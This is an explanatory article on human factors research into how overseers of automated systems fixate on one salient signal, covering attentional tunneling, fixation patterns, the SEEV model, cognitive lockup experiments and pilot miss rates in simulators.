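# Fixation on a single salient signal by human overseers of automated systems

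## What does it mean for an overseer to fixate on one signal?

Fixation on a single salient signal is an error in which a person supervising an automated system attends to one conspicuous reading, alarm or number, neglects others that bear on the same question, and sometimes then corrects the system far more than needed. Psychologists and accident investigators have described the error for decades in pilots, control-room operators and doctors. People who supervise AI models do similar work, but researchers have studied them much less, so it is only a conjecture that findings about pilots apply to them.

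An overseer is a person who watches an automated or learned system and can intervene in it. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, without a programmer writing each rule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight of AI as monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for action to reduce a risk. Overseers rarely see the system's state directly, so they have to infer it from signals to decide whether to intervene. A signal is any reading, alarm, cue or metric from which somebody judges that state. Signals differ in salience, which is how strongly they draw attention, whatever their importance.

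Suppose an overseer monitors an automatically controlled steam boiler using five indicators: water temperature, steam pressure, water level, feedwater flow and fuel flow. The temperature indicator starts to flash, making it the most salient of the five, though it may not be the most informative. Temperature and pressure rise together in a steam boiler, so a steady pressure reading would give her good reason to suspect the thermometer. If she watches only the flashing indicator, she will miss this evidence and may cut the fuel to a boiler that is running normally.

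### Attentional tunneling

Attentional tunneling means keeping attention on one source of information or one task "longer than optimal, given the expected cost of neglecting events on other channels". *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) gave this definition and reviewed the evidence for the effect, which researchers had described well before then. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes the definition in full. How long is too long therefore depends on what could go wrong elsewhere in the meantime. Watching the flashing temperature for thirty seconds is harmless if nothing on the other four dials can go wrong in that time, but five seconds is too long if the water can run low in three.

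That harm is hard to estimate, so experimenters mostly count what people miss instead. *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, lists missed rare events and worse performance on other tasks as the two most common measures. Begault and colleagues counted how often people failed to pick out a spoken call sign while memorising a sequence on a touchpad.

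Unlike the short version above, Wickens's definition also covers attention that stays too long on a "diagnostic hypothesis", an idea about what is wrong. This part of the definition overlaps with the next term.

### Fixation and its three patterns

Fixation is a failure to revise an assessment or a course of action despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) gives a full account of it, drawing on De Keyser and Woods (1990). In that account, the first assessment is usually sensible given the partial information people have early in an incident. As the incident develops, people miss new evidence, discount it or explain it away. The book's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979.

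Woods and colleagues call behaviour fixation only if it persists over time and the person had opportunities to revise, meaning cues that could have prompted a revision if the person had observed them and interpreted them properly. If the boiler's only instrument were a thermometer, an overseer who believed a faulty reading would be wrong but not fixated. Requiring such cues also helps to separate fixation from plain inexperience or ignorance.

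This requirement is hard to apply fairly, though. Once people know the answer, the cue that pointed to it looks obvious, even to the person who missed it. Woods and colleagues warn that an investigator who decides afterwards which cue "should" have alerted the overseer is in great danger of hindsight bias. Some discrepant readings are also false alarms that a good diagnostician ought to ignore. An overseer who pursued every discrepant reading would make the opposite error of jumping from one part of the problem to another in an uncoordinated way, which the psychologist Dörner called "thematic vagabonding".

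De Keyser and Woods described three patterns of behaviour in people who fixate. The one closest to the flashing indicator is "this and nothing else", in which a person holds on to one explanation, goal or strategy and repeats the same action or rechecks the same data, often despite noticing that it is not working. *Fixation bias in healthcare* (2023), published by the French health authority HAS, describes a patient who came back to hospital three months after shoulder surgery with severe pain, fever and low blood oxygen. This was during the pandemic, and the team suspected pneumonia from Covid-19. The tests were negative, but the surgeon still believed the problem was respiratory, treated her for pneumonia and sent her home. Two months later a different surgeon found septic arthritis in the shoulder. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) describes a case from anaesthesia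 in which the patient died. The team had trouble ventilating the patient through a newly placed breathing tube, attributed this to a spasm of the airways, and considered neither a kink in the tube nor any other cause.

In "everything but that", the person considers many hypotheses but never the correct one. To an observer, the person seems to jump incoherently from one action to the next without success. Ortega and Nasrullah's example is a child who went into cardiac arrest after receiving an intravenous mixture with ten times the prescribed potassium. The team tried vigorously to resuscitate him but did not think of potassium. The label seems too loosely applied here, because their account mentions no cue that pointed to potassium at the time, which the test set by Woods and colleagues requires.

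In the last pattern, "everything is O.K.", the overseer discounts several signs that something is going wrong. On the boiler panel, the temperature reading flashes and the pressure climbs, but the overseer decides that the instruments have been malfunctioning since the morning.

Only the "this and nothing else" type of fixation involves clinging to one thing. An overseer with the "everything but that" type may be checking every dial in the room, and one who thinks everything is O.K. may not be focusing on any particular signal. Fixation is therefore a broader category than fixation on one signal, so a count of "fixation errors" in an accident database does not measure how often a single conspicuous reading misled people.

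### Where attention goes and what a person believes

Tunneling concerns where a person's attention goes, while fixation concerns what they believe or are trying to do. Medical writers often run the two together. Fioratou, Flin and Glavin, in *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010), say that a fixation error occurs when a practitioner concentrates on a single aspect of a case "to the detriment of other more relevant aspects", which could describe either. The two often occur together. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* uses the term "anchoring" for the usual way that tunneling leads to fixation. A clinician notices a specific feature early, forms a hypothesis from it, and sticks to that hypothesis at the expense of understanding the whole situation. But each can also occur without the other, and there is some experimental evidence for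 both cases.

*Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024) reports a flight-simulator study of tunneling without a mistaken diagnosis. Eighteen military pilots had to keep the wings level against rolling disturbances, in cloud, with only a projected horizon line as a guide. In some runs they also had to turn their heads to keep a moving target inside a circle, and the instructions gave both tasks equal priority. The experimenters counted stick movements in the wrong direction, which steepen the roll. Pilots averaged 2.8 of these with no target to follow, 3.9 with a large circle and 4.9 with a small one. The large circle was so easy that they kept the target inside it essentially all the time, yet they still controlled the wings less accurately than with no target. A wrong-way movement may well come from a momentary misreading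 of the horizon, but no pilot in this experiment was holding on to a theory of what was wrong with the aircraft.

Van der Burg and colleagues only suggest that tunneling explains the result, and the ordinary difficulty of doing two things at once would produce similar numbers. Inferring attention from performance is also risky in research on scarcity, where "tunneling" means the narrowing of attention that supposedly comes from being short of money or other resources. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* reproduced the behaviour that the original researchers had found in a computer game, but argued that the structure of the game explained it better than any shift of attention.

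Eye-tracking avoids some of that risk, and it provides an example of a wrong belief without a narrowed gaze. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) asked 19 hospital residents to diagnose twelve written cases. Each case came with a provisional diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, which was wrong half the time. Residents' accuracy was 57% with a correct suggestion and 20% with an incorrect one. Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion spent 3.9 seconds on the passages that pointed to the right answer, about as long as those who accepted a correct one (4.0 seconds), which suggests that narrowed attention was not the reason for their errors. Residents who overturned a wrong suggestion spent 6.3 seconds on those passages.

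So these residents looked at the contrary evidence for a normal length of time and reached the wrong diagnosis anyway. The sample is small (the 6.3 seconds rests on 22 observations, with a wide spread), and all the text was on the screen from the start, so the experiment could not test whether fixation persists as an incident unfolds. Some residents may not have known enough to see what the evidence meant, and Staal and colleagues think that knowledge of the specific case is important. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that showing an overseer the neglected signal will be enough.

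*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, an analysis of 200 reported incidents, uses a similar division. It sorted errors by whether the clinician failed to perceive something, failed to comprehend it, or failed to project what would happen next. When linked errors occurred at several levels, the coders recorded only the most basic one. For example, if a clinician had not attached the oxygen sensor and so did not realise that the patient's oxygen was falling, they recorded a failure of perception. This rule is reasonable, but such a tally will undercount failures of comprehension that are linked to failures of perception.

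### Neighbouring terms

Several other names describe failures of people who watch machines, and writers do not always keep them apart from tunneling and fixation.

- Vigilance decrement is a decline in detection with time on watch. In the fourth hour of a quiet shift the boiler overseer misses a dim warning lamp that she would have caught in the first ten minutes. No rival signal has to be competing for her attention.
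- Complacency is checking a system less than it warrants because it has been reliable. An overseer who has seen a year without a fault stops walking over to read the water level. Wickens lists complacency induced by automation among the conditions that produce tunneling, so one may lead to the other.
- Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or its silence, without checking other evidence. The alarm software raises no alert, and the overseer concludes that the boiler is fine with a high pressure reading in plain view.
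- Inattentional blindness is failure to notice a visible but unexpected event while attending to something else. In the well-known demonstration by Simons and Chabris, people absorbed in a film of a basketball game fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. It can happen in a few seconds and requires no wrong belief about anything.
- Metric fixation is treating a measure of a goal as if it were the goal. A call centre judges its service by the length of calls, and the staff learn to hurry callers off the line. Nobody has overlooked a signal through inattention; the organisation has chosen the wrong thing to care about.

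In practice, the line between tunneling and inattentional blindness is blurred. *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, a signal-processing article on detecting tunneling in pilots, repeats Wickens's definition and then treats inattentional blindness and its auditory counterpart, inattentional deafness, as the two main variants of tunneling. Begault and colleagues call them related phenomena. Their reading fits Wickens's definition better, because that definition depends on how long attention stays in one place, and a person can miss the gorilla without having watched the ball for too long.

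### Neglect and over-correction

All of this concerns how an overseer forms a picture of the system, which is separate from what she then does. Over-correction is an intervention larger or more frequent than the system's true state warrants. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish failing to detect inaccurate outputs from failing to intervene effectively, and they add that oversight can itself introduce errors.

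An overseer who fixates on one signal may over-correct, as she does in the boiler example by cutting the fuel, but in real cases people have also done too little or nothing. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet were busy with a landing-gear problem and, according to *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, were unaware of an audible alert as the aircraft descended towards the ground, so they made no correction. *Fatal septic shock due to Capnocytophaga canimorsus bacteremia masquerading as COVID-19 pneumonia* reports a patient whose rapid Covid test came back falsely positive. The doctors fixated on that diagnosis and were late to give the antibiotics that a bacterial infection called for.

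Overseers can neglect other signals and still make the right correction. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which the patient's blood pressure fell because a large dose of sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers it, was running in by mistake. The team was occupied with the falling pressure and did not look at the bags of fluid on the stand until they went to hang another. Yet the drugs they chose to raise the pressure were ideal for counteracting the one they had overlooked. Woods and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that human performance can be robust as well as fragile.

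Overseers also do not always neglect other data when one number is conspicuous. *Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity* tested a monitor that reduces an unconscious patient's response to pain to a single index. The researchers had defined relying on the index alone as one type of error, and no participant made it in two versions of the test. However, six participants in one version and seven in the other misunderstood what a low value meant. An overseer can likewise read all five dials on the boiler, conclude correctly that it is running slightly hot, and still close the fuel valve much too far.

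## Why does attention settle on one signal and stay there?

One thing often draws an overseer's attention to a signal and another keeps it there. A flashing light can explain why she looks at the temperature reading in the first second, but it does not explain well why she is still working on it four minutes later. Psychologists have mostly used models of eye movements to study how signals capture attention, and experiments on how people switch between tasks to study how signals hold it.

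### What captures attention

SEEV is a model of where people look, named after the four things it uses to make the prediction: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, describe it and trace it to earlier work that includes a 2003 article by Wickens and others on pilots. The four terms apply to each place a person might look:

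- Salience is how strongly the signal draws the eye.
- Effort is the work of moving the eyes there from wherever they are now.
- Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that something new will be there, which depends largely on how often the signal changes.
- Value is the importance of the task multiplied by how relevant the signal is to it.

In its simplest additive form, with every term weighted equally, the model is:

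attractiveness = salience − effort + expectancy + value

share of attention = attractiveness of one signal ÷ total attractiveness of all signals

The model repeats this calculation about three times a second. Each time, the chance that the eyes move to a place, or stay on it, is proportional to how attractive that place is.

Suppose the boiler overseer has only two indicators to watch. The temperature reading is flashing right in front of her, and the water gauge is a dim dial at the far end of the panel. The water gauge has more value because a boiler that runs dry can be wrecked. With invented scores, the model gives:

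| Indicator | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 62% |
| Water level | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 38% |

If only expectancy and value counted, the temperature reading would score 4 against 7 and get 36% of her attention. (A strict expected-value calculation would multiply expectancy by value and give it 29%.) The other 26 percentage points come from the flashing and the distance to the water gauge. *Executive Control* calls salience and effort "nuisance" properties because they pull attention away from where a well-informed person would direct it. In this example, stopping the flashing (salience 1) would lower the temperature reading's share to 44%, and moving the water gauge next to it (effort 1) would lower it to 53%. Doing both would lower it to 36%.

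Wickens and colleagues say that experts' scanning is closer to optimal than less skilled people's. But expertise cannot remove every risk, because expectancy can also mislead. In SEEV terms, the complacency described earlier is a low expectancy learned from a long run without faults.

SEEV explains why people look at some instruments more than others much better than it explains why they neglect one for a long time. Even with the scores in the table, the overseer has a 38% chance of looking at the water gauge at each step. If each step is independent, she has only about a 1% chance of going three seconds without looking at it, so something else has to explain how people ignore an instrument for minutes.

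### What keeps attention there

One possible explanation is that people resist switching tasks. Wickens and colleagues built a companion model for people with more tasks than they can do at once, in which the ongoing task is more or less "sticky" and the waiting tasks are more or less attractive. To estimate the basic tendency to stay, they pooled 25 estimates from 15 studies and found that people stayed with the current task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%). In many of these experiments, people were told to do two tasks equally often and to switch between them at random, so an unbiased person would have switched half the time. All 25 estimates of the switching rate were below half.

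The bias toward staying on the current task seems to be real, but the evidence comes mostly from choices made within about a second, and many of the studies did not overload participants. The bias is also too weak to explain attentional tunneling alone. In the model, the shortest time on a task is about 0.7 seconds. A person with a 60% chance of staying at each such step would have less than a one in a thousand chance of still being on the task after ten seconds. Staying much longer therefore requires conditions that raise the probability of staying at each step.

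Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2016), in *The role of time on task in multi-task management*, studied when people resist switching tasks by having them manage four concurrent tasks, performing one at a time. An existing theory predicted that resistance would decline the longer a person had been at a task. It did not decline overall, but it increased when people had more to hold in working memory and when a tracking task became less stable. If this carries over to control rooms, an overseer will be most reluctant to look elsewhere when she is keeping several readings in her head and the system is fluctuating, which is roughly when a second fault would be most dangerous.

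Interest also keeps people on a task. *Executive Control* cites a meta-analysis of phone use while driving, in which real conversations tended to disrupt driving more than less engaging, artificial mental tasks. A task's official priority seems to matter less than one would hope. Wickens and colleagues describe experiments from Gutzwiller's doctoral research in which people favored a salient, easy task over one rated as more interesting and more important.

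In this model, salience applies only to tasks that are waiting. The flashing can attract the overseer to the temperature problem, but once she is working on it, interest, priority and difficulty determine how firmly she stays. If the water gauge had its own alarm, the salience of that alarm could still help draw her away.

#### Display elements that form one object

The way a display groups its parts can also hold attention. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent surface in front of the pilot, putting the symbols and the outside world in the same line of sight. Looking from one to the other therefore takes almost no effort, in the SEEV model's sense. Yet pilots in simulators have fixated on the symbols and missed events outside.

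Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, investigated an explanation based on perceptual objects. People tend to see elements that share a "common fate", such as moving together, as a single object. The symbols on a head-up display move together and separately from the scene behind them, so a pilot may attend to them as one object and to the scene as another. The experiments showed that common fate was enough to produce this object-based attention and that it works mainly by inhibition, which suggests that attending to one object holds back the processing of others. The size of the effect also depended on how people chose to focus.

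A pilot can look straight at the runway through the symbols on a head-up display without attending to it, which is a problem for anyone who uses eye movements to measure attention. The implications for a panel of fixed dials are less clear, because the dials do not move together.

#### Evidence that bends to fit the diagnosis

The overseer may also look at a second signal, take it in, and interpret it in a way that supports what she already believes. Some problems invite this. In a "garden-path" problem, strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer, and later cues, usually weaker, point to the right one. The name comes from sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which most readers take "the old man" as the subject and have to start again when they find no verb. ("Man" is the verb.)

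The faulty boiler thermometer is this type of problem. Once the overseer has decided that the boiler is overheating, she can attribute the steady pressure to a slow gauge. If she cuts the fuel and the temperature reading does not fall, she can attribute that to heat stored in the metal. Each explanation is reasonable on its own.

Suppose an overseer initially considers overheating and a faulty thermometer equally likely. She then sees a flashing reading that is 20 times as likely if the boiler is overheating. Every later cue is independent and three times as likely if the thermometer is faulty. After two later cues, the odds are still 20 to 9 in favour of overheating, so a perfect reasoner would keep the first diagnosis. After the third, they are 27 to 20 against it, and an overseer who keeps a running total changes her mind. If she instead compares each new cue with the original odds of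 20 to 1, finds it too weak and forgets it, she will keep the first diagnosis however many cues arrive.

An overseer who persists after one or two contrary signs may be weighing the evidence wrongly rather than fixating on one signal. This fits the hospital residents described earlier, who read the contrary evidence and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Rebuilding one's picture of a problem may also take effort. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* proposes that people think rigidly to avoid the effort of representing a task in detail and of switching from one representation to another. On this view, an overseer sticks with "overheating" partly because it is a simple picture she already has.

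### Stress and time pressure

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses. He thought that the cues least relevant to the main task drop out first. Mild arousal can therefore improve performance by removing distractions, while stronger arousal harms it because useful cues start to drop out too. Which cues an overseer stops using depends largely on what she takes the main task to be. If she has decided that the boiler is overheating, the water gauge is a side issue and would be among the first cues she stops using.

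Some later findings on time pressure and workload fit this idea. Schreuder and Mioch, in *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, summarise research in which people under time pressure stopped considering several alternatives and processed information more superficially. A simulator study with 16 pilots, *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, measured how long they took to start a new, high-priority task. Its results suggest that time pressure, more tasks and the effort these demanded made pilots more likely to stay with their current task.

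Other findings fit less well. In an experiment by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006) that Schreuder and Mioch describe, people dealt with emergencies on a ship. When the load was highest, they switched between tasks far more than the best strategy required, which looks more like the uncoordinated jumping that Dörner called thematic vagabonding than like a narrowing of attention. In research on groups, members under time pressure attended to all the available information but discussed only what seemed especially relevant, which suggests that the narrowing happened after perception. Training also matters. Kerstholt (1994), in *Het effect van training op de selectie van een beslisstrategie*, a Dutch report on training and decision strategies, found that high time pressure made people worse at combining information only if they had received minimal training.

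These studies varied deadlines, workload or training rather than arousal itself, and most did not count how many cues people used, so they test Easterbrook's claim only indirectly. They are still evidence against a simple version of it, in which pressure always narrows attention. An overloaded overseer may fixate on one dial or keep switching between them all, and practice seems to offer some protection.

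### Cognitive lockup: limited capacity or a choice?

The sharpest dispute about why attention stays on one signal is over the cause of "cognitive lockup", the tendency to keep working on one fault while others develop. Some researchers think people lack the mental capacity to handle a second fault, while others think people could handle it but choose to finish the first.

The term "cognitive lockup" comes from Moray and Rotenberg (1989). Mioch, Looije and Neerincx (2010), in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, describe their experiment, in which participants supervised a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant with four subsystems. One scenario had a single fault, and another had a second fault that appeared in a different subsystem before anyone could have dealt with the first. Participants were much slower to turn to the second fault than to the first. Mioch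 and colleagues say that Moray and Rotenberg attributed this to limited capacity for processing information, although Mioch's later paper with Schreuder says that the study offered no explanation. The delay is consistent with either limited capacity or a decision to postpone the second fault.

Kerstholt and three colleagues (1996) had people supervise four simulated ship subsystems and let them stabilise a subsystem when further faults occurred, which would have given them more time. Most participants did not use this option and dealt with the faults one after another. Participants also generally stopped monitoring while they were diagnosing a fault. This makes a pure shortage of capacity somewhat less plausible as an explanation, because participants had an easy way to relieve the pressure. But they may not have appreciated how the faults would develop if left alone.

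In *Sticking to plans*, a doctoral thesis that Kerstholt co-supervised, Meij (2004) asked whether people stick to plans because of a capacity limitation or a decision-making bias. Participants fought fires on a simulated ship by clicking on each fire to show they had detected it, working out its priority and the right treatment, and then putting it out. According to Mioch and colleagues, when a second fire started while participants were still busy, they detected it but left it until they had solved the first, so they had not stopped watching. Meij also made some fires harder to diagnose. If limited capacity caused this lockup, harder diagnoses should have made it worse, but they did not.

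Meij then tested what affects the choice to stay with a fire or switch. Schreuder and Mioch report that lockup fell when the benefits of switching clearly exceeded the costs, but the costs had to be disproportionately low before people would leave the current fire, and some lockup remained even then. People who had invested a lot in a fire tended to stay with it if they had nearly put it out, but to abandon it if they still had far to go. If they were simply honouring sunk costs, one would expect them to stay in both cases. Meij suspected that a large investment made people feel short of time.

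Schreuder and Mioch tested that suspicion with 46 people, mostly students and staff of a Dutch research institute, using a similar task. Participants asked up to four yes-or-no questions to find the right treatment for an ordinary fire. An urgent fire broke out after the first or third question. Participants gained one point if they put out the ordinary fire and lost one if it burned down. For the urgent fire, they gained or lost three. The experimenters set the deadlines so that anyone who finished the ordinary fire first would lose the urgent one.

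Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 11% of scenarios when they had asked only one question, and in 43% when they had asked three. Those near the end of the task also took longer to switch, at 5.9 seconds against 4.1. Time pressure made no difference to either measure. Singh's review, *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (2025), wrongly states in one passage that this experiment found significantly more lockup under time pressure, but gives the result correctly in a later one.

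Participants who had nearly put out the ordinary fire stayed with it about as often under low time pressure as under high, which favours a bias towards completing things over a calculated risk. Staying could have been a sensible gamble only under high time pressure, when switching near the end meant losing the ordinary fire and scoring 2 points. Finishing first would score 4 points if the urgent fire lasted long enough and minus 2 if it did not. The screen did not show how long the urgent fire would last, but finishing first was the better bet for anyone who put the chance of saving both above two in three. Under low time pressure there was no reason to gamble, because the timer showed plenty of time to put out the urgent fire and come back for all 4 points.

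The bias was partly correctable. Lockup fell from 34% of scenarios on the first attempt to 21% on the second, although the effect of being nearly finished remained. The participants were not supervising a real system and did not have years of practice at it, so the percentages should not be applied to operators.

The simulator study of pilots is the main evidence that load does matter. It is small, and according to its summary, load only "might partially" explain lockup. But its participants were professionals in a realistic setting, and it measured delay in starting an urgent task, which could grow with load even in a pilot who intended to switch.

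The two accounts are also less opposed than they look. Mioch and colleagues modelled lockup as a decision with a cost attached. A person leaves the current goal only when:

priority of the new goal > priority of the current goal + cost of switching

In the model, a goal's priority rises while it waits. Suppose the current goal has a constant priority of 5, the new one starts at 4 and gains 1 a minute, and switching carries a penalty of 2. The person switches after three minutes instead of the one it would take without the penalty, and the extra two minutes are the lockup. In an example Singh gives from the European project behind this model, a pilot watching a thunderstorm near the destination recognises an engine failure but keeps watching the storm for a while before dealing with it.

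Limited capacity is one reason switching is difficult, and the person's decision rule determines how much that difficulty delays her. The fire experiments fit this combination fairly well, provided that being close to finishing also makes it harder to leave. They do not support the part of the model in which switching becomes harder when time is short. For now, the evidence that people postpone dealing with faults they have noticed seems stronger than the evidence that they are unable to deal with them. However, that conclusion comes mostly from a task in which the second fire was easy to see. Kerstholt's participants, who neglected monitoring while they diagnosed, may have had a different problem.

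### When focusing is efficient, and when it becomes an error

Staying with one thing is often the right policy, because switching takes time even when the tasks are trivial. *Executive Control* describes an experiment by Jersild (1927) in which people working through a list of numbers were substantially slower when they alternated between adding and subtracting three than when they did only one. Pilots supervising two simulated drones lost more than a second when they switched between subtasks. People also take longer to resume a task if they left it in the middle of a step rather than between steps, and after some interruptions they had to start again from the beginning. In Detroit in 1987, pilots interrupted their takeoff preparations to answer air traffic control, then resumed the checklist at a point beyond the setting of the flaps. The plane crashed, and more than 100 people died.

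It therefore makes sense for an overseer to finish a step before she looks up, or to wait until the system is steady, if her other tasks allow it. *Executive Control* describes a model by Freed (2000) with four considerations: a waiting task's urgency, its importance, its duration, and what is lost by switching. Urgency here means the time left until the deadline minus the time the task will take. If the boiler's water will run low in three minutes and restoring it takes two, the overseer has one minute to spare. Finishing a 40-second check of the thermometer first is efficient, but finishing a 90-second check for the same reason is an error.

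She needs to know the water level to work out how much time she has, but the level is shown on the gauge she is not watching. Planning also uses some of the capacity that the tasks need. When Raby and Wickens (1994) increased the workload of pilots flying a simulated approach to an unfamiliar airport, the pilots dropped the least important tasks first, but they did not reschedule the most important ones as well as they could have. The better performers started important tasks earlier and switched between tasks more quickly.

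## How much do fixated monitors miss in experiments?

Pilots in flight simulators have missed about a third of the unexpected events that experimenters introduced, and nearly half when the event was their first surprise. In other experiments, miss rates have ranged from under 10% to more than 80%. Because tunneling is not the only cause of misses, experimenters have to estimate its effect by comparing conditions, such as the same flight with and without a display that tends to hold attention.

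### Surprises in the flight simulator

In a 1980 NASA simulator experiment, Fischer, Haines and Price had an aircraft taxi unexpectedly onto the runway while pilots were landing. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, recount that pilots took longer to respond with a head-up display than with instruments lower down, and that two of the eight pilots never saw the aircraft. The experiment was too small for statistical tests, and although the observed miss rate was 25%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

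Later researchers studied more absorbing cockpit displays. A synthetic vision display shows a computer-generated picture of the terrain ahead, and a highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. Wickens and Alexander (2009) examined whether such displays cause attentional tunneling. Summarising this research in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) report that pilots missed hazards on or near their flight path often enough to be of concern, and missed more of them when a compelling 3-D display attracted their attention.

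The same article pools the simulator research on "off-nominal" events, rare departures from normal operation such as a radio tower in the flight path, another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. An earlier conference version, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), counted 35 suitable studies. The journal article counted 34 and took its miss rates from 25 of them. The researchers divided total misses by total events across studies, so larger studies counted for more. A companion paper, *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), gives the example of one study with 1 miss in 5 events and another with 30 in 50, which together make 31 in 55, or 56%.

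The overall miss rate was 32%. All the events were clearly visible to a pilot who expected them and looked in the right place. The researchers compared miss rates on five variables:

| Variable | Miss rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 48% for a pilot's first off-nominal event, 29% for later ones | 19 points |
| Location | 39% for events inside the cockpit, 29% for events outside | 10 points |
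| Head-up display | 39% with, 31% without | 8 points |
| Highway-in-the-sky display (outside events only) | 45% with, 22% without | 23 points |
| Phase of flight | 50% in departure, 47% in cruise, 39% in approach, 20% in taxi | 30 points from highest to lowest |

The highway-in-the-sky comparison is the most relevant to tunneling. When the researchers restricted it to first surprises outside the cockpit, pilots missed 55% with the display and 33% without it, so the display seems to have raised the miss rate by about 22 percentage points. In all ten studies the display was on the instrument panel, so at least part of the increase came from pilots spending less time looking out of the window.

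The five differences should not be added together, because the studies differed in more than one way. Many of the studies with a first surprise outside the cockpit also used a highway-in-the-sky display, so some of the 19 points for surprise probably belong to the display. Pilots with a head-up display missed fewer first surprises than pilots without one (37% against 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant). Wickens and colleagues suspect that this is because some of the pilots without a head-up display were flying with a highway-in-the-sky display instead. The departure figure comes from one study of eight pilots.

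The location result is the least certain. The conference version gives 55% for events outside and 19% for events inside, the reverse of the journal article's result, and its own closing summary says that pilots detect rare events better in the forward view. The journal article and the companion paper agree, so their figures are better to use, but they are too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

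Hooey and colleagues also looked at errors in air traffic control instructions, which are closer to what a person reviewing written output has to catch. Pilots missed 69% of the errors when instructions arrived only as text on a screen, compared with 38% when a controller also spoke them. Instructions that were physically impossible to obey, such as a "climb" to an altitude below the aircraft, were easier to catch than unsuitable ones, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway. Pilots missed 85% of the unsuitable instructions when they came only as text. Overall, pilots missed about as many errors with a map of the route (64%) as without one (65%). Applying these percentages to people who check the output of AI models would be a stretch, but they suggest that a plausible error is much harder to catch than an absurd one.

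### When a compelling display helped

Absorbing displays do not always cause attentional tunneling. In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), Iani and Wickens found that pilots with a highway-in-the-sky display were better at noticing other things. Forty instrument-rated pilots flew three curved approaches in a simulator with a synthetic vision display. Half had a tunnel to follow, and the other half followed written commands for heading and altitude.

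On the third approach, a weather system on the navigation map unexpectedly changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between a short route and a longer detour. The system moved too slowly for pilots to see the movement as it happened, so they had to check the map and notice the new direction. Air traffic control also gave half the pilots a spoken warning. The experimenters later asked the pilots whether they had noticed the change.

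Of the pilots with the tunnel, 40% missed the change, compared with 80% of those without it, including all ten who had neither the tunnel nor a spoken warning. This is probably because the tunnel made flying much easier, which left pilots more attention for the map. Pilots with the tunnel strayed from the intended path by 15 metres on average, compared with 203 metres for the others.

Iani and Wickens suggest two reasons their result differs from earlier ones. Watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, whereas in other experiments the event was a complete surprise. The weather map was also inside the cockpit, while in the experiments that found tunneling the event was visible only outside. If they are right, a display that holds attention is most dangerous when the neglected event is unexpected and somewhere else. For events people know they should monitor, the display's effect on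 workload may matter more.

The measure of noticing is rather weak, though, because it relied on the pilots' memories after the flight. The experimenters excluded pilots who said they had noticed the weather only after the spoken warning, yet those who received a warning still reported noticing the change more often (60% against 20%). The warning should not have helped pilots notice something before they heard it, so some may have misremembered the order of events. The tunnel also had no statistically reliable effect on which route pilots chose, but with five pilots in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

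### When the automation does something unexpected

Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues have studied surprises caused by the automation itself, rather than by the weather, other traffic or a failed instrument as in these experiments. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012), people operated a ground robot remotely and had to identify a target. At a critical moment, a low battery made the robot head back to base on its own. Most participants did not work out why and kept trying to identify the target. Their heart rates rose and their eyes moved around the display less, which fits the "this and nothing else" pattern of fixation.

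Pilots reacted differently in *Automation Surprise in Aviation* (2015). Dehais's group put 16 pilots in a moving flight simulator and created a conflict between them and the autopilot. Eye-tracking showed that the pilots searched excessively and inefficiently without finding the explanation. The overloaded participants in the ship-emergency experiment behaved similarly.

An overseer whose automation behaves oddly may fixate on one thing or search widely, and either reaction can leave her without a correct diagnosis. The experiments differed in too many ways to show when to expect each reaction. The robot operators had a goal that the automation had interrupted, which may have given them something to focus on.

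### Looking without noticing

Simulator studies mostly record whether a pilot responded, so they cannot distinguish a pilot who never looked at a hazard from one who looked but did not take it in. Wickens and colleagues extended the SEEV model to predict misses, which they treated as failures to look. In their model, a simulated eye moves around the cockpit twice a second, and an event counts as missed if the eye does not land on it within 7.5 seconds. That limit fitted data from an earlier experiment but had no strong theoretical basis. The model predicted six of the pooled miss rates to within 14 percentage points each, with a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and actual rates. This is a fair result for a model of this kind, although six points are very few for a correlation.

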